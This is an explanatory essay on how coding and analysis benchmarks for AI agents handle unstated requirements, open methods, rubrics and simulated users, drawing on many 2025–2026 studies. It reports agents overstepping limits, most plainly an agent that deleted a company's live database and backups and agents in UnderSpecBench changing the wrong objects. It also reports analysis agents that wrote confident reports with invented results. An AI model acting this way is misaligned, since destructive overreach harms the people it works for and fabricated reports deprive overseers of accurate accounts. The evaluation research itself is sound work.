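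Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 tasks. About half had faults in the grading software or the environment, and 141 had tests that required something the instruction didn't state. One of the 141 came from vuls, a security scanner, and involved listing the applications on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, the agent had to use the name of its folder. Two agents sensibly reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". No agent had solved the task before, but all five systems they tried solved it once the instruction said to remove ".app". The earlier failures therefore probably weren't due to a lack of programming skill.

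Other tasks were like the vuls task. Of 27 repaired instructions that Dan and colleagues examined, 18 belonged to tasks that every agent had failed before the repair. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of them. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the revised benchmark, though the removal of 89 tasks and many repairs to the grading also contributed to that score.

### Should the prompt change, or the grader?

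An evaluator who finds a hidden requirement can either state it in the prompt or stop enforcing it. Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests, which keeps the prompt as the user wrote it but may let bad work pass. Their looser test for pylint-4661 would accept a folder that the issue gives no reason to use.

Dan and colleagues changed the instructions rather than the tests. They required each instruction to state any behavior that a hidden test checks, but not how the reference solution achieves it. They fixed 119 of the 141 tasks with unstated requirements this way, usually by adding an exact value, a piece of text or an ordering. They discarded the other 22, mostly because the tests checked how the original developer had written the code, and stating that would have given away the answer.

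Some of the original instructions in Pro were already too detailed. One, from the email service Tutanota, specified which block of code to update inside a particular function. The repaired version describes only the error that the application should report, so the agent has to find where to make the change.

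## What goes untested when the prompt states everything?

Removing every hidden requirement from a test also has a drawback, because the test no longer checks whether the agent notices problems on its own. Suppose the audited spreadsheet in the manager's folder gives March sales in thousands of dollars and the other eleven months in dollars. An agent that follows the dictated request adds up the cells and reports a wrong growth figure. The test's writer could prevent this by adding "March is in thousands, so convert it first", but then the agent only has to multiply one number by a thousand. A real manager may not know about March and relies on the analyst to notice.

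This is the strongest case for leaving things out. Part of a professional's job is to find problems that the requester hasn't thought of, and a prompt that lists every constraint and edge case tests only whether the agent can follow the list. Let *n* be the chance that an agent notices a problem unaided, and *h* the chance that it handles the problem correctly once it knows. Then

pass rate when the prompt names the problem = *h*

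pass rate when it doesn't = *n* × *h*

Suppose two agents each correctly handle 90% of the problems they know about (*h* = 0.9). Both score 90% when the prompt names the problem. If the prompt doesn't name it, and one agent notices 90% of problems while the other notices 30%, they score 81% and 27%.

### A version of git that could write anywhere

Jonathan Gabor reached the same conclusion in *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?* (2026) after asking GPT-5 mini to write a minimal version of git, the program developers use to track versions of a project's files. The result passed some simple tests, but Gabor found four problems on closer inspection. Two violated explicit instructions, so it would be fair to add tests for them, and one was a defensible design choice. The fourth was that the program could save and change files outside the repository, the folder it was supposed to manage. Someone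 restoring an old version of a project might therefore overwrite a file elsewhere on the computer.

The instructions didn't mention this danger. Gabor, who audits benchmarks, would call a test for it overly strict, because the agent would be penalized for something nobody had told it. Adding the rule to the instructions would make the test fair. But a writer who does this for every edge case ends up measuring instruction-following and implementation, while an agent replacing a developer would have to think of such details itself. Gabor suspects this partly explains why agents' benchmark scores have risen faster than their usefulness, and encourages benchmark creators to leave out some requirements, especially those a human developer would find obvious.

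A later model, GPT-5.2-Codex, did better overall, but its program still allowed changes outside the repository in 75% of runs. Gabor ran it only "a couple times", and at least four runs are needed to get 75%. If three out of four runs had the flaw, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The experiment shows that a stronger model can miss the same danger, but not how often, and current models are stronger than GPT-5.2-Codex.

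### Finding a problem and handling it when told

In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman tried to measure noticing separately. Their benchmark, DiscRun-Bench, covers data preparation, or turning raw files into tables ready for analysis. Each of its ten task groups uses data with known problems. In every group, one request mentions none of the problems, and two or three others use the same data but usually include a hint. Some hints name a particular problem, while others tell the agent how to respond, for example by stopping or by skipping the bad data and reporting it.

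One file lists the members of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with all the names for a given date in a single cell. An agent that read only the first name in each cell could produce a normal-looking table of returns for one company instead of the whole index. The code would run without errors, and the user might build weeks of analysis on the mistake.

DiscRun-Bench gives separate scores for the agent's data and its warnings. A program compares the data with known correct values, then searches the agent's output, including the written answer, for signs that it reported the problems, such as a gap in the data. A full pass requires both correct data and a report of the problems, and an agent that manages only one gets partial credit. The search of the written answer relies on keywords, so it could miss an unusual wording or credit a passing mention.

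Chen and Arifuzzaman ran Claude Haiku 4.5 three times on each of 39 combinations of request and supporting material. They then repeated the runs with a routine meant to make the model check for hazards itself. Before starting, Haiku wrote a short plan listing the goal, the files it would probably need and the topics its answer should cover. After finishing, it checked the answer and could try again. The routine contained nothing specific to any dataset.

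| Share of problems that Haiku reported | Usual setup | With the routine |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the prompt didn't name | 57.1% | 73.9% |
| Problems the agent had to report to pass | 75.9% | 93.4% |
| Main measure | 73.8% | 89.8% |

The main measure uses unnamed problems for requests without hints and required problems for all other requests. The rows cover different mixes of problems, so the gap between the first two rows is only a rough guide to how much a hint helps.

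Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that Haiku often failed to mention problems because its setup included no instruction to look for them. That is plausible, but the experiment also changed how the software read the answers. In 22 of 147 runs with the usual setup, Haiku put an otherwise acceptable answer inside an extra layer of formatting, and the software rejected it, whereas the new routine's software accepted such answers. This difference in software accounts for nearly half of the rise in Haiku's overall task score, from 0.71 to 0.90. Chen and Arifuzzaman couldn't calculate its effect on the warnings, so some of the 16-point rise may come from warnings Haiku was already writing. Two weaker models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini, gained nothing from the routine.

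What an agent notices also depends heavily on the kind of problem. Haiku missed 1 of 19 problems with units, and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed none. But when the documentation supplied with a file described the wrong format, Haiku missed the mismatch in all 18 cases and Sonnet in 18 of 19. A test built on errors like the March figure would make both models look almost perfect.

### Acting on the wrong thing

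A professional also observes limits that nobody spells out. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which an agent was reportedly working on the test copy of a company's system. Its instructions didn't confine it to the test copy, and it deleted the company's live database and the backups.

In UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of DevOps requests, agents' success fell most when the target was vague. A program also compares the system before and after each run to find violations, where the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the request needed, for example by running a command that affected other people's files.

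When the request gave the target's unique name, agents changed a wrong object in 9.6% of the runs in which they acted. That rose to 75.1% when the request used a phrase that fitted several objects, and the share of actions that went too far rose from 31.4% to 87.0%.

The table shows the percentage of all runs for each combination of harness and model. A run can involve both kinds of violation.

| Harness and model | Acted | Did only what the user intended | Changed a wrong object | Went too far | Asked a question |
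|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 83.0 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 44.4 | 1.7 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5 | 25.3 | 20.3 | 31.0 | 10.5 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48.4 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 44.5 |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 47.7 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 26.0 | 38.3 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1 | 15.5 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 31.8 |

DeepSeek V4 would come first on a leaderboard that counted only successes, but it also did the most damage, because it hardly ever stopped. About 56% of its actions broke a limit, the same share as for Haiku in Claude Code.

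If three branches fit the phrase "the old one", no agent can know which the user means, so a low success rate is weak evidence against the agent. Changing the wrong branch is much stronger evidence, because any competent engineer knows not to delete someone's work on a guess. The agents also showed little sign of weighing the consequences. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and in 64.0% when it would affect a shared or live system.

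The results for going too far are easier to dispute because Ji and colleagues allow one intended action per task. They acknowledge that engineers might disagree about what a few of the tasks require at minimum.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't finished

Software maintainers expect more from a change than working code. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared automatic tests with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions, one per task, and judged none ready to merge.

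Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, and three had formatting or similar faults. One didn't do its main job correctly. METR roughly estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, while the original tasks had taken maintainers an average of 1.3 hours.

An agent could have learned most of these expectations from the projects, which are well documented and full of examples. METR reviewed the issues and believed none required private knowledge. METR's instructions covered some aspects of testing, so the missing documentation is a clearer example of an unstated requirement than the missing tests. Both projects also have unusually high standards.

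METR repeated the comparison in 2026 with 296 changes by five models, this time reviewed by four active maintainers who didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one. After METR adjusted for noise in the reviews, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the automatic tests. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents. But some rejections didn't concern unwritten standards, because the changes broke other code or failed to fix the original problem.

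METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. A firm can write down its house style once and give it to every agent, so a test that supplies the style guide is realistic. But nobody can describe the March error in advance, and an agent told to check for problems would still have to find it.

### Does an unstated requirement test judgment or mind reading?

A reader of Gabor's post defended the models, arguing that a reasonable developer might agree that the program should never write outside its folder, yet leave the check out of a minimal first version, especially without knowing what the program was for. The reader guessed that agents would do much better if the prompt described the work as production code for a billion-dollar company. If so, the prompt could state the program's purpose without mentioning files or folders, and the agent would still have to think of the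 danger.

The objection holds for some unstated requirements but not others. Nearly any competent analyst who found growth of 12% in one spreadsheet and 8% in the other would tell the manager which figure the note used, so an agent that doesn't mention the discrepancy shows poor judgment. Including a pie chart shows only that the agent didn't know the chair's preferences. OpenAI's "reasonably inferable" standard draws a similar distinction, but someone still has to decide which requirements meet it.

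In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) show how hard that is. For 163 real coding tasks, they listed the requirements that the issue left implicit, an average of 4.5 per task. In one task, a program wrongly strips spaces when it imports tab-separated files. The unstated requirement is that the fix must not affect comma-separated files, which a careful developer would probably infer because the issue reports the problem only for tab-separated files.

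Agents solved 31.5% of the tasks on average. A model reviewed the failures, and for most of the 18 combinations of model and harness, the most common cause it found was a missed or misunderstood requirement. Such failures made up 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, depending on the combination. But Zhou and colleagues compiled their list of requirements while looking at the original developer's solution. They checked that the project's evidence supported each requirement, but a developer with only the issue and the old code might still not have thought of it. Some of the requirements concern interfaces and naming, where a developer's personal choice can easily look necessary afterward. The 24.5% to 46.0% may therefore include failures to guess the developer's preferences as well as failures of judgment.

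Even an expert's explicit reason for a requirement may not show that other experts would infer it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a coding benchmark with deliberately short prompts, in which the agent has to infer what a project's maintainer would want. One task asks for a new function, `LOG_WARNING`, to replace the existing code wherever the program prints a warning. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the others directly. The user would see exactly the same text, but the solution scored zero because the maintainer required the whole message to go through the function. The maintainer's reason is sound, since a later change to the function might otherwise affect only the first line. But one maintainer's opinion can't show whether most C++ programmers would have put the whole message through the function.

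### Trying the brief prompt on people

An evaluator could use a panel of practitioners to check whether a prompt can fairly leave a requirement unstated. The practitioners should come from different firms, so that the evaluator doesn't mistake one firm's habits for the whole profession's. Each would do the task independently, with the brief prompt and the files but not the rubric or the reference solution. The evaluator would then show them each unstated requirement and ask whether they would fault work done from that prompt for not meeting it.

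| Met the requirement unprompted | Call its absence a fault | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | Nearly all | Leave it out of the prompt and grade it |
| Some or few | Nearly all | Grade it, but report how often people met it |
| Some or few | Some or few | State it in the prompt or stop grading it |

The middle row matters because professionals make mistakes too. Perhaps only three in ten developers would add a check to stop their version of git from writing outside the repository, but nine in ten would be embarrassed to have missed it. The check would then be a legitimate requirement, but an agent that missed it 75% of the time would be doing about as well as the developers.

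People may also agree too readily once they see a requirement written down. The evaluator can test for this by mixing in plausible requirements that aren't in the rubric. If the panel also says that failing to meet most of these is a fault, its agreement about the real requirements is weak evidence.

A small panel can identify an obvious preference, but it can't show that nearly everyone shares a requirement. If a proportion *q* of all practitioners would meet the requirement, all *k* members of a random panel would meet it with probability *qᵏ*. When *q* is 55%, all members of a five-person panel would still meet it about one time in twenty. The same is true for a panel of ten when *q* is 74%, and for a panel of twenty when *q* is 86%.

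Having ten people do a seven-hour task is expensive. Asking them what they would check before handing over the work would be cheaper, but the question might make them think of things they would otherwise miss, as the planning routine may have done for Haiku.

The panel should vote on individual requirements rather than on whether the whole work is acceptable. In METR's 2026 study, maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. The age of the changes and the lack of the usual automatic checks may explain some of the disagreement, but the result suggests that an overall verdict depends partly on who gives it.

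The panel also needs to see exactly what the agent will see, including any misleading suggestion like the one Huang and colleagues added to an *AM-Bench* prompt. Otherwise the panel might call something a fault even though the prompt encouraged it.

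## How can work be graded when the agent chooses the method?

Practitioners who agree on every requirement can still give different answers. Suppose the manager's folder holds sales for three years, 100, 150 and 120 (in thousands of dollars), and the manager asks for average annual growth. Sales rose by 50% and then fell by 20%, so the simple average is

(50% − 20%) ÷ 2 = 15.0%

Another analyst might look for the constant rate that would turn 100 into 120 over two years:

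√(120 ÷ 100) − 1 = 9.5%

The compound growth rate and the simple average are both correct. Many finance professionals would prefer the compound rate, because 100 growing by 15.0% twice reaches 132. But someone who wants to know the expected growth in a single year has a reason to use the simple average. If the answer key contains only 9.5%, an agent that reports 15.0% gets the same mark as one that misread the spreadsheet.

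The two figures differ by roughly half the variance of the yearly growth rates, so they diverge most when growth is erratic. With sales of 100, 110 and 120, both methods give 9.5%. An evaluator can therefore sometimes avoid the problem by choosing data on which the sensible methods agree. The agent can still choose its method, but the test then leaves out the cases where that choice matters most.

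### Trained analysts disagree too

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same records of 2,053 soccer players and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Of the 61 analysts, 38 had a PhD. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

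The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position. Whether to control for position depends on whether the question is about the difference between dark-skinned and light-skinned players overall or only among players in the same role. Neither the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs, nor other analysts' ratings of each team's work readily explained the spread in estimates. A grader therefore couldn't have found the "right" estimate by trusting the most highly rated teams.

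Results can even point in opposite directions. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 71 teams tested a hypothesis about immigration and social policy. A quarter of their estimates were significantly negative and 16.9% were significantly positive.

*The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Portner, 2025) tested whether fuller instructions make analysts' results more alike. In the study, 146 teams analyzed DACA, a US program that gives work permits to some immigrants who arrived illegally as children. The teams estimated how much the program changed the chance that eligible people worked full-time. Each team did the task three times, with less freedom each time. The table shows the interquartile range, the distance between the top and bottom of the middle half of the results.

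| Instructions | Range of estimated effects, in percentage points | Range of sample sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice of method | 3.1 | 295,187 |
| Groups to compare defined | 4.0 | 29,144 |
| Groups defined and data already cleaned | 2.4 | effectively 0 |

The estimates spread out in the second round largely because some teams didn't fully follow the prescribed design. The narrower range in the third round is only weak evidence of convergence, because the change wasn't statistically significant. Even with the same data and the same groups to compare, the teams still disagreed a good deal.

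### Do AI agents disagree in the same way?

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading records for one large stock fund and asked them to test six hypotheses. One was whether trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found it rose by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found it fell by 4.6% a year. Both can be true, because the dollar value of trading also depends on the share price. This choice accounted for about 95% of the variation in the agents' answers.

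The choice also depended on the model. Only 60 of the 150 Claude agents (40%) counted shares, compared with 34 of the 35 agents (97%) that Gao and Xiao ran with OpenAI's Codex. A benchmark with the share figure as its answer key would fail most of the Claude agents, and one with the dollar figure would fail at least 34 of the Codex agents. A leaderboard built on either key would mostly rank the models by how their agents chose to measure volume.

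After agents reviewed each other's work in writing, 42% of them changed a measure, but their results varied almost as much as before. The agents then saw the five top-rated reports, and many copied them. In the volume task, 87% of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. An evaluator therefore shouldn't base an answer key on what most agents say, especially if they have seen each other's work.

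The wording of the prompt can also influence the agent's conclusion. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran almost 5,000 analyses of three datasets, including the soccer data. They told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate but left the method open. Some prompts were neutral, some described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, and some told the agent to look for supporting results. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most insistent prompt than with the skeptical one. Prompts that only called the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

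Other experiments have had mixed results on how much an agent's assigned beliefs matter. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. But in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), giving agents an anti-immigration researcher's outlook changed their methods without shifting their overall estimates or final verdicts. That experiment had 20 runs on a single question, so the effect probably varies with the topic and the strength of the wording. Evaluators can avoid most of this influence by keeping the prompt neutral. They still need several runs, because *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that an agent's analysis can change even when the prompt and settings don't.

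### Ways to grade an open method

An evaluator who wants to ask about average growth has several options, and each changes what a pass means.

| Approach | How it would work for the growth question | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| State the convention | The prompt asks for compound annual growth | The agent can carry out a named method |
| Accept several answers | The key includes 9.5% and 15.0% | The agent's answer matches a method the evaluator thought of |
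| Mark the reasoning | A rubric gives points for the right data, a suitable method and correct arithmetic | Enough of the steps were sound |
| Compare whole results | Experts choose between two notes | Experts preferred this note to the other |
| Require declared assumptions | The agent says how it averaged, and the grader checks the figure against that | The figure follows from a stated, acceptable method |

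### Stating the convention

Grading takes the least effort when the question states the choices an agent would otherwise have to make, since a program can then check a single number. *BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) does this for many choices in its 928 financial research questions. Its rules require each question to state any assumption that isn't obvious, along with units and rounding.

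One question asks how fast the recurring revenue of Udemy's business division will grow over a year. It tells the agent to assume that existing customers renew at large customers' current rate and that new customers add $25 million. The agent has to find the current revenue ($527.20 million) and the renewal rate (97%), then calculate the growth (1.74%).

Every competent analyst should get that figure, but only because the question makes the forecast's main assumptions for them.

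Some evidence suggests that detailed instructions bring agents' answers closer together. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the soccer study, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. But they tried only one team's method, and the experience of the DACA teams suggests that some analysts will depart from a prescribed design.

### Accepting more than one answer

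The evaluator could instead accept both 9.5% and 15.0%. Accepting everything between them would be a mistake, because an agent that misread 120 as 125 and then compounded would report 11.8% and pass. Even with a short list, the evaluator would have to decide whether a rough method is good enough, such as dividing the total growth of 20% by two and reporting 10%.

For a complicated analysis, the list of acceptable methods can become very long. Gao and Xiao had one agent list the choices an analyst could make in ten published studies, and another judge whether each option was defensible. Of the 1,857 options, the second agent rated 952 valid, 281 invalid and 624 questionable. The whole process, including running the analyses, cost a median of $56 per study. That is cheap, but someone would still need to decide whether the questionable third belong in an answer key, and a grader using that key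 would fail any sound method missing from it.

Another way to limit the answers is to ask a multiple-choice question. Stancil's *Building a better data agent benchmark* describes a task in ADE-bench, a benchmark for data analysis agents. An analyst has calculated average lap times to see whether racing drivers have become faster, and the agent must choose the flaws in this analysis from six options. One option is that the tracks may have changed.

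A program can grade the answer, but the agent only has to recognize a flaw that is already on the list. Stancil accepts this loss of realism, arguing that the questions are useful if stronger agents do better on them. But he reports that models sometimes considered angles the benchmark's creators had not, and models get no credit for those when the list is fixed.

### Marking the reasoning

A rubric can give credit for sound work even when the final number is unexpected or wrong. In BigFinanceBench, two models read the agent's searches, calculations and answer, then mark each step against a rubric written by a finance professional. The rubrics contain 15,656 criteria worth 36,241 points in total.

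The best systems, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earned an average of 58.8% of the points per question. The best score for final answers was 44.3%. Newer models would probably do better on both measures, but the gap shows how much partly correct work gets no credit when only final answers are graded.

The rubric also helps show where agents go wrong. When an agent had found every input and chosen every definition correctly, it usually did the calculation well, and nine of the ten models earned between 84.1% and 87.6% of the calculation points. Most of the difference between models came from whether they reached that stage. A grader that saw only wrong final numbers might have wrongly blamed the calculation.

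Grading the steps as well as the final answer can change how models rank. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more correct final answers than Gemini 3 Flash (34.9% versus 26.2%) but earned fewer rubric points (40.7% versus 43.0%). The choice of judge can also change the ranking. The two judges almost always agreed on whether a final answer was correct, but one scored GPT-5.5's reasoning 5.3 points higher than the other did. GPT-5.5 ranked first with one judge and third with the other.

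Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UpBench*, apply rubrics to 322 real jobs from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. Experienced freelancers turn each job post into 5 to 20 criteria, and freelancers then mark each one as pass or fail, with written feedback. Each criterion has one of four labels:

- Critical criteria decide whether the work is acceptable at all.
- Important criteria should be met in good work.
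- Optional criteria cover desirable extras.
- Pitfalls are things the work should avoid.

The pitfall label is especially useful when the agent chooses the method, because it can rule out a bad method without requiring a particular good one. For the growth question, a pitfall could be "presents 15.0% as the steady rate that takes sales from 100 to 120". An agent could avoid it by calculating the compound rate, or by using the simple average and describing it correctly.

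Some UpBench criteria come straight from the client's post. In one post, the client asks for six advantages and three disadvantages, each under 42 characters. When a post is vaguer, the freelancer writing the criteria has to interpret it without seeing the client's messages or the work the client eventually accepted, so those criteria may reflect what the freelancer would have wanted.

Experts can agree on the criteria and still disagree on the marks. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), independent experts reviewed the rubrics for 1,100 questions in law and finance and accepted 93.9% of the criteria. But when pairs of experts used the rubrics to mark answers, their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.589. Kappa is 0 when markers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. BigFinanceBench's two judges agreed more closely on final answers, with a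 kappa of at least 0.95, probably partly because checking whether a number is 1.74% takes less judgment than deciding whether a paragraph of legal advice explains a risk properly.

### Comparing whole results

Experts who compare finished work don't need a list of acceptable methods, and they can recognize a good approach that nobody expected. For GDPval's 220 published tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues showed experts the request, the files and two or more unlabeled results, and asked them to rank the results.

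This takes a lot of time. The average comparison took over an hour. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt:

220 tasks × 3 attempts × 3 experts = 1,980 comparisons

That is about a year of full-time work for every model tested, so OpenAI also trained an automated grader. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the experts themselves.

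To see what 71% might mean, suppose that one result in each pair really is better and that each expert independently recognizes it with probability *a*. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.71

and *a* is about 0.82. A perfect grader would then agree with any one expert 82% of the time. On these assumptions, the automated grader has more room to improve than the five-point gap suggests. But 71% could also mean that the experts judged carefully and valued different things, in which case some pairs have no single better result. The agreement rate alone can't tell us which explanation is right.

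Graders who compare outputs also judge the presentation along with the method. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work and inspect the layout of its files, the experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. Much of the visible improvement was in formatting, including the removal of stray black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs. The comparisons weren't perfectly blind either, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name and other models had recognizable styles.

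A manager may reasonably prefer a better-looking note. But if the evaluator wants to know whether agents choose sound methods, the experts need to judge the methods separately.

### Asking the agent to declare its assumptions

An answer is much easier to check when the agent states its method, as in "average growth was 15.0%, using the simple average of the two yearly rates." The grader can then decide whether the method is acceptable and repeat the calculation.

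In the trading data, the middle half of the 150 agents' estimates for volume spanned 10.69 percentage points, but at most 0.25 points among agents that had made the same choice between dollars and shares. A grader that knew the agent's choice could therefore set a narrow tolerance. But for market efficiency, several choices mattered, and knowing the most influential one hardly helped. The middle half of the estimates spanned 2.43 points overall and between 1.45 and 2.73 points among agents that had made the same choice. Here the agent would have to declare much more, and the grader would have to reproduce more of the analysis.

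The declaration may also be false or incomplete. In early trials by Bertran and colleagues, some agents wrote confident reports with invented results. In the main experiment, another model read each transcript to check that the reported numbers came from the agent's own calculations. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs with neutral, skeptical or favorable prompts, but more than half of those with prompts that told the agent to seek support. An agent can also try ten methods, report the most convenient result and accurately describe how it got that one. The grader needs a record of everything the agent tried to detect this.

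Another drawback of asking for assumptions in the prompt is that the test no longer shows whether the agent would have disclosed them unprompted. If that matters, the evaluator can leave the request out and reward disclosure in the rubric, provided that practitioners agree a competent analyst would state these assumptions without being asked.

### When a rubric rewards its author's method

A rubric can bring back the hidden requirements that an open method was meant to avoid. Suppose its author compounds the growth rate and writes these criteria:

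| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Finds sales of 100, 150 and 120 | 3 |
| Calculates total growth of 20% | 2 |
| Takes the square root of 1.2 | 2 |
| Reports growth of 9.5% or 15.0% | 3 |

The last line accepts either answer, but an agent that takes the simple average loses four points for skipping steps it didn't need. An agent that compounds might also lose points on the first line, because its calculation doesn't use the 150. Like an over-strict software test, the rubric penalizes correct work that differs from the author's.

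Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this with a rule of thumb. An author should include a step only if at least 95 of 100 finance experts would agree that it belongs in any perfect answer, whichever legitimate method the answer uses. But nobody polled 100 experts, and the author still has to imagine the other methods.

The Udemy question shows how easily a rubric's author can overlook a valid method. Its rubric expects the agent to calculate the revenue kept from existing customers ($511.38 million), add the $25 million from new ones to get $536.38 million, and compare the total with today's revenue of $527.20 million. Another analyst could skip both totals. Existing customers reduce revenue by 3%, and new customers add 25 ÷ 527.20, or 4.74%, so revenue grows by 1.74%. The answer and reasoning are the same, but a judge who applied the rubric literally would withhold 14 points for the missing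 formulas and totals, more than the 10 points the rubric awards for the correct final percentage.

Independent review can catch such problems if the reviewer does more than read the rubric. In BigFinanceBench, a second finance expert repeated the calculation for every question and checked the criteria. According to the surviving records, reviewers made substantive comments or edits on 81% of the questions. The Udemy criteria still passed, perhaps because the reviewer calculated the answer the same way as the author or didn't notice that the totals were optional.

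A more demanding check is to grade a second valid solution with the rubric. The evaluator has another expert do the task without seeing the author's answer, as Dan and colleagues did with their repaired coding instructions. If the second expert's work is sound but loses points, the evaluator can see which criteria depend on the author's method. For the Udemy question, the criterion "calculates retained revenue of $511.38 million" could become "accounts for the 3% loss of revenue from existing customers", which both methods satisfy.

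A second expert may choose the same method, so it helps to also ask for a solution that uses a different one. The evaluator should also grade a plausible wrong answer, such as one that uses the renewal rate for all customers instead of the rate for large customers. If that answer earns nearly full marks under the new criteria, the criteria are too loose.

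## What changes if the agent can ask questions?

A careful rubric can accept any sound method, but it doesn't help an agent that can't know what the manager wants. If only the manager knows whether to remove exchange-rate effects from the growth figure, a full prompt gives the answer away and a brief one forces the agent to guess. The evaluator can instead keep the prompt brief and give the missing detail to a user the agent can ask.

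If no user answers the agent's questions, the better response can score worse. Suppose the manager is equally likely to want either figure. An agent that picks one at random passes half the time, while an agent that asks and waits for a reply never passes. If someone answers, the agent that asks passes whenever it can do the calculation, and the one that guesses still passes half the time. Unanswered questions distorted AM-Bench's comparison of harnesses in this way.

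### What a simulated user knows

Hiring a person for every run is expensive, so a language model usually plays the user. In LHAW, Pu and colleagues give this model the full prompt, the brief prompt the agent received and a list of the details they removed. The agent can send questions through a tool, and the model answers them from the full prompt. In the stricter of two versions, the model must not guess or explain how to do the work. If the agent asks for two details and the full prompt contains only one, the model supplies that one and replies that it isn't sure about the other.

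A simpler design is to write the answers in advance. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026), a benchmark of programming problems, does this, so a question about the order of a list always gets the reply "Sort it descending." Every agent receives the same answer, but the script has no answer to a good question that its writer didn't foresee.

The evaluator also decides how much the simulated user knows. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) lets the simulated user reveal which files need changing, which many people who report a bug wouldn't know. Claude Haiku 3.5 solved 36.9% of issues when it obtained the file names and 24.8% when it didn't. The two groups of issues may differ in other ways, but some of the successes with file names probably depended on an answer that few real users could give.

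### Removing details and checking whether they matter

Pu and colleagues start with 222 tasks from the tool-use benchmark MCP-Atlas that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each passed at least once in three attempts. Gemini 3 Flash then divides each prompt into small pieces of information and scores each piece on how critical it is and how easy it is to guess.

Suppose a prompt names an input file and an output file, and using the wrong name for either would make the task fail. The agent can't infer the output file's name, so that name's priority for removal is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The agent might find the input file by listing the folder's contents, so the input name's priority is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

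Gemini 3 Flash then removes one or two pieces from the prompt and tidies the sentence. One prompt included an instruction to use attendance data and salary rates "to calculate the total earnings for each employee". The brief version drops that phrase but still specifies a payroll file with a "Total Earnings" column, so a capable agent could work out what to do. To test whether a removal matters, Pu and colleagues run agents on the brief prompt several times with nobody to ask, and label that prompt by the results.

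| Label | Result of the trial runs |
|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run failed |
| Divergent | At least one run succeeded, but the results varied |
| Benign | Every run succeeded |
| New task | Every run failed with the same result, which a model judged to be a correct response to the shorter prompt |

They discard prompts with the last label. For example, removing "between the ages of 18 and 34" from a request to find users leaves "find all users", which is a complete request with a different answer.

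This process produced 233 brief prompts from 13 tasks set in a simulated software company. Pu and colleagues labeled 146 of them outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. The process used guessability scores to favor removing details that agents were unlikely to infer, but agents still recovered some of them.

### How much success do answers restore?

The final MCP-Atlas set has 100 brief prompts. The table shows the percentage of these that each model solved at least once in three attempts, first with nobody to ask and then with a simulated user.

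| Model | Full prompt | One piece removed | One removed, with a user | Two pieces removed | Two removed, with a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

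Asking questions raised Opus 4.5's score by 13.2 points on prompts missing one piece of information and by 41.9 points on prompts missing two, and its final score was higher on the second group. A second gap can't make a task easier, but the two groups contain different tasks (38 and 62 prompts, judging by the percentages). An agent may also be more likely to notice a problem when two pieces are missing.

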